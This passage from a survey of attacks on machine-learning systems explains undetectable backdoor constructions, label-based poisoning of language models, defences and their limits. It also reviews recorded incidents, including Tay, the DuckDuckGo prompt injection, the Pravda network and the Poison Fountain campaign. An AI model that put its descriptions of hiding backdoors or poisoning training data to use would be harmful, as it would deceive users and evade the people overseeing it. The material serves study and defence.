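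### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Voting and differential privacy assume that the developer runs the training honestly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked what a customer can check when the supplier is dishonest. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company secretly sells applicants advice on which insignificant digits to change on their applications so that the model always approves them.

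One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier adds a hidden check to the model, which an input passes if its altered digits form a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ would be as hard as forging a signature. This hides the backdoor only from customers who can query the model but not inspect it.

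The other kind of construction withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. The supplier uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. The proof for one type of model relies on lattice problems, which some modern encryption also relies on, and the proof for another relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

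These backdoors also undermine tests for evasion. A supplier could claim to have trained a model that resists adversarial examples, but deliver one that looks the same and lets anyone with the key construct an adversarial example from any input.

However, the proofs about inspection use very simple models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these models have only a single layer of random weights. Other researchers have extended the result to language models with a technique for scrambling programs, but the technique remains impractical.

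Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and compresses the input. For these networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could let something dangerous pass as harmless. They also report a flaw in one of the 2022 constructions that lets people without the key create stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The later layers must also meet strict conditions, so the result still does not cover today's chatbots.

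A stranger who can only poison data has less power than these suppliers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that reach the model only through the labels on training examples. To plant one, the attacker needs a training procedure that can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

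Kaneko tested triggers made of 16 numbers on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's model followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the model nor the defender did better than chance.

The examples are hard for the defender to get. Kaneko searched the poisoned model for inputs that produced the planted reply, which worked for triggers of up to eight strings but mostly failed with ten. The search also required knowing the reply in advance. The theorem also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key. Even so, the theorem is a good reason to treat data poisoning and tampering by a supplier as separate risks.

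### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. If an addition program gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, a user who wants 17 + 25 can pick a random number u, ask the program for 17 + u and 25 − u, and then ask it to add the two answers. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. A planted wrong answer to "17 + 25" does no harm, because the user almost never asks that question directly.

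Similar methods provably work for machine learning when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model. But the proof depends on knowing the general form of the correct answers, and nobody knows that form for photographs or conversations.

Randomised smoothing may seem more practical, but it is not a reliable substitute. It also replaces one query with many, but these all use inputs close to the original, and a dishonest supplier can make the model wrong about all of them. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues found that added noise can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input are. However, a supplier who expects the noise can design the backdoor to survive it.

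### Guarantees at the scale of current models

Certificates from voting are usable for fine-tuning if the owner can run hundreds of copies of a small model, but they don't extend to pretraining. Guaranteeing safety against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 voters. If 501 voters split the 260 billion tokens that suit a model with 13 billion parameters, each would get about 520 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters.

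Differential privacy has gone further. Google used it throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At that setting, changing one sequence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about e², or 7.4. A membership test with 0.1% false positives could therefore identify at most about 0.74% of the sequences that occurred once in the training data. Google judged the resulting model about as useful as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. For ten poisoned sequences the factor rises to e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the same training gives no useful guarantee against poisoning. Fine-tuning with differential privacy on hospital records is a more realistic use, because all the sensitive data enters at that stage.

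Smoothing is practical for image classifiers if their owners can run the model hundreds of times per picture. It gives no comparable guarantee against prompt injection, where the attacker can add as much text as they like.

Theory supports a few narrow comparisons. Membership inference is the least serious attack in terms of what a defender can prove, because a developer who accepts the loss of accuracy can limit every version of it. Tampering by a supplier is the hardest to detect, and so the most serious by that measure, at least for the simple models in the proofs. But the backdoors in the 2022 constructions work by giving the supplier a reliable supply of adversarial examples, so each use does the same harm as a successful evasion attack.

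Poisoning by outsiders and evasion are harder to compare. One certificate covers 249 fine-tuning examples and another covers a change of length 0.58 to an input, and no formula converts one into the other. To compare them, a defender would have to know how hard it is to plant the examples or make a larger change, which depends on the system. The theorems also describe the worst an attacker could do, not how many attackers have the access and motive to try.

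## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

A ranking of attacks should also take account of what attackers have done outside theorems and experiments. Evasion has the clearest public record, including a fraud that reached federal prosecutors. Attackers also regularly try to poison spam filters. But none of the cases below proves that an outsider changed a large language model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. Several recent incidents that the press called poisoning affected only what a chatbot found on the web when answering a question.

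### Wigs, blurred pictures and hidden attachments

In the second half of 2020, the face-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks it ran for American state employment agencies. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of somebody else to try to claim unemployment benefits. The figure excludes any attempts that succeeded without ID.me noticing. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

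Some of these tricks are evasion only in a loose sense. If a fraudster holds up a photograph of the real claimant, the face recogniser may match it correctly, and the failure is in the check that a live person is present.

Real attackers don't seem to need gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Of these, 100 (about 2%) were adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The detector sends uncertain cases to human analysts, so these 100 may have done no harm. The study left out attacks that the detector approved with high confidence, which would be the most successful ones.

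*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a simple example from Google's defence of Gmail. When the same attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last copy, so a spammer added an invisible first copy full of reputable web domains. Criminals could also buy services, sold with a warranty, that tested a malicious file against antivirus programs and disguised it until none of them detected it. This market is good evidence that evasion is profitable, but it doesn't show how much damage evasion causes.

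Prompt injection is harder to judge because OWASP's incident data contains relatively few cases. Some of the most alarming examples are experiments. ExecutiveGov mentions one in which researchers got ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another which showed that an attacker could hijack a smart home.

In 2026, an attack reached ordinary users when DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit group, r/poisonai, had been posting the story along with other absurdities. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes this as poisoning, but it was almost certainly indirect prompt injection in NIST's sense. According to RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, the summary cited a fake local news site and a genuine ABC News story about an Ohio man who had died of rabies.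 DuckDuckGo admitted that people had deliberately tricked its tool and said it had fixed the problem, though it couldn't have retrained the models its chatbot runs on, which belong to other companies.

### Spam filters and Tay

Google's spam filter is the best-documented target of deliberate poisoning. Bursztein writes that the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail to shift the filter's boundary in their favour. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked. Vassilev and colleagues list what may be the same attacks, though they date them to about 2016 and describe spammers sending millions of emails rather than filing false reports.

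Another recorded attack targeted VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. Somebody submitted slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the service would misclassify the family.

Bursztein uses "poisoning" more broadly, to include a 2017 campaign in which 4chan users gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings. That stretches the term, because bad ratings can lower an app's ranking even if no model is trained on them.

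Tay is the most famous case and one of the least clear. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and offensive messages. Vassilev and colleagues call it the first real-world poisoning attack. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that people had produced some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no training. Tay composed other offensive tweets itself, and some of those probably did come from what users had taught it, since it updated in real time on its conversations. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not disclose the exact flaw, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage was poisoning.

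Gmail's filter, VirusTotal and Tay all kept learning after release. An attacker could examine the current model, send it examples and wait for the next update, which is far easier than planting text for a model that a developer may train next year. These cases are a good reason to treat poisoning as an everyday risk for any system that learns from its users, but they are weak evidence about poisoning of pretraining data.

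### Sabotage at ByteDance and tampered downloads

In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for allegedly sabotaging the training of an AI model. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that the intern tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business. It asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

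Fortune (2024) cites social media posts that claimed losses of up to $10 million, about nine times what ByteDance later sued for. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company dismissed claims that losses were on that scale and that thousands of processors were affected.

If the allegations are true, this was a training-time attack by an insider who did not need a clever way to reach the data. But the apparent aim was to make training fail. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the intern planted hidden behaviour or that a released model learned anything wrong.

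A malicious model file on a public repository may contain ordinary malware that runs when somebody loads the file, or weights that make the model itself misbehave. Only the second is model poisoning, so a count of malicious files is not a count of poisoned models. Poisoning is also much harder to prove than malware. People know about the backdoor in Gaperon-8B because the model's developers planted it and said so. None of the three real poisonings that Vassilev and colleagues list involved a model that the victim had downloaded.

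### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts their number at 150. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions.

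News coverage was unclear about how this happened. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about "retrieved data", the pages a chatbot looks up before answering. An operator can keep those pages out of the chatbot's answers by blocking the sites.

Later studies found very different rates, mainly because they used different questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids* describes an audit in April 2025 that put 13 questions to four chatbots, eight times each. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) repeated a falsehood and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets hardly cover, so the auditors attributed them to gaps in the available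 information rather than successful manipulation. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for including answers in its count even when they flagged a claim as disinformation.

At the other extreme, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The study chose subjects because they had little or no mainstream coverage, and it too attributes the result to what the models retrieved.

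The Pravda network may not be the main source of the problem. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* describes a NATO-affiliated study of 31,739 answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. The answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 4,531 times, but only 44 of those citations were to Pravda sites. They cited the Russian foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik far more often.

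A citation shows that a model retrieved a page, but it can't rule out that the page also affected the model's training. In the 2025 audit, only four of the 21 answers that repeated a falsehood cited a Pravda link to support it. The other 17 could have come from other websites, from training or from a bad guess.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, provides the best evidence about training. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If those pages passed the Dolma 3 filters as often as the English pages that Graf and colleagues tested, about 14% of the time, some 5,400 would enter a training set. That is far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a trigger for gibberish, but that result did not cover political claims that other pages contradict.

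DFRLab's audit shows that developers could easily train on pages from the Pravda network, but it doesn't show that a model has learned from them. The model DFRLab tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, before most of the network's pages existed. For Pravda, DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data therefore goes further than the evidence.

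It did find older propaganda in the model. When the investigators entered the first sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, Llama produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. So the text was in the training data, but there is no sign that RT wrote it for that purpose, and a model that can complete the article does not necessarily present its claims as true when a user asks about Ukraine.

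The investigators couldn't get Llama to reproduce pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them. They infer that archived pages aren't always used for training. That is true in general, but the test is poor evidence for it, because models rarely reproduce text they have seen only once or twice. Common Crawl archived pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, without their text, because the pages loaded it with JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run.

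Even the intent behind the Pravda network is uncertain. DFRLab thinks the network is "almost certainly" meant to influence language models. The researchers who named the tactic "LLM grooming" write only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

### Campaigns to spoil training data

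The Poison Fountain project, launched in January 2026, gives website owners links they can hide in their pages to lead AI crawlers to an endless supply of subtly broken code. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's stated aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and reports a source's claim that its members work for major American AI companies. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, describes a program that feeds nonsense to crawlers with the more modest aim of making scraping unprofitable.

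Nobody has shown that either project damaged a model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter and clean their data before training. Broken code without a trigger is availability poisoning, the kind of poisoning that developers are most likely to notice. Developers can also use the samples that a campaign releases to the public to build a filter.

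### Extraction as evidence

Outside research, those who use training-data inference are often investigators or litigants. DFRLab's test on the RT article used an extraction attack as an audit. It also got Llama to produce phone numbers and addresses from company press releases. Those were public, but the same method might recover a private number that appeared often enough in the training data. The German copyright ruling on memorised text gives authors a practical reason to try extraction too. None of these cases involves a stranger using a model to expose somebody's private records.

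Sorted by intent, proof and harm, the main cases look like this:

| Case | Intent to attack | What the evidence establishes | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me | Clear | Evasion attempts, and success in one alleged fraud | Part of a $2.5 million scheme |
| Phishing detector | Clear | Evasion by simple picture edits | Unknown |
| DuckDuckGo | Clear | Planted pages changed an answer through retrieval | A false answer, since corrected |
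| Gmail filter | Clear | Repeated attempts to affect training | Unknown |
| VirusTotal | Reported | Submission of misleading samples | Unknown |
| Tay | Clear for some users | Offensive output, partly without any training | Offence, and a withdrawn product |
| ByteDance | Alleged | A claim of tampering with training code | One disrupted research project, by the company's account |
| Pravda network | Disputed | An effect through retrieval, none yet through training | Some false answers |
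| Poison Fountain and iocaine | Declared | No effect on a model | None shown |
| RT article | None shown | The text got into training | None shown |

### Attacks that nobody noticed

This table could make poisoning look like a minor risk, because it wouldn't include the best poisoning attacks, which their victims don't know about.

That reply is stronger for some kinds of poisoning than for others. Suppose attackers have successfully poisoned ten systems, and each case has an independent chance q of becoming public. The chance that the public hears of none is

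(1 − q)¹⁰

Suppose ten attacks have taken place. If each had a 50% chance of becoming publicly known, as might be true of availability poisoning, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 0.1%. If each had a 2% chance, as might be true of backdoors, it would be 82%. The 50% and 2% are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on the exact figures. A lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that few attackers have wrecked a major model, but almost no evidence about how many have planted backdoors.

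Companies may also not disclose attacks they notice. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024, but the story became widely known only after rumours spread in October. If victims notice half of all availability attacks but disclose only a fifth of those, q falls to 10% and the chance of hearing nothing about ten attacks rises to 35%. Poisoned data also takes time to reach released models. Pravda pages began to pile up in Common Crawl in late 2024, and models trained on them may take a year or more to appear.

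None of this justifies ranking poisoning first, however. A lack of reported backdoors is certain if none exist and 82% likely if ten do, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion in either direction. If being hard to detect counted as evidence of danger, every other attack that is hard to detect would also rank higher. An evasion attack that completely fools a phishing detector never reaches an analyst, and a membership test can consist of one ordinary-looking query, so membership inference would have at least as good a claim to first place as poisoning.

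A hidden backdoor also does no harm until somebody uses it. If criminals were using backdoors to steal on a large scale, victims would notice the missing money, even if they blamed an ordinary model error. The lack of reports of such losses is therefore better evidence about how much harm backdoors have done so far than about how many exist.

Organisations can test for a risk before an incident occurs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the US Census Bureau tested whether an attacker could reconstruct people's records from its published statistics. The results led it to use differential privacy for the 2020 census, but with ε = 19.61, which gives a very weak formal guarantee.
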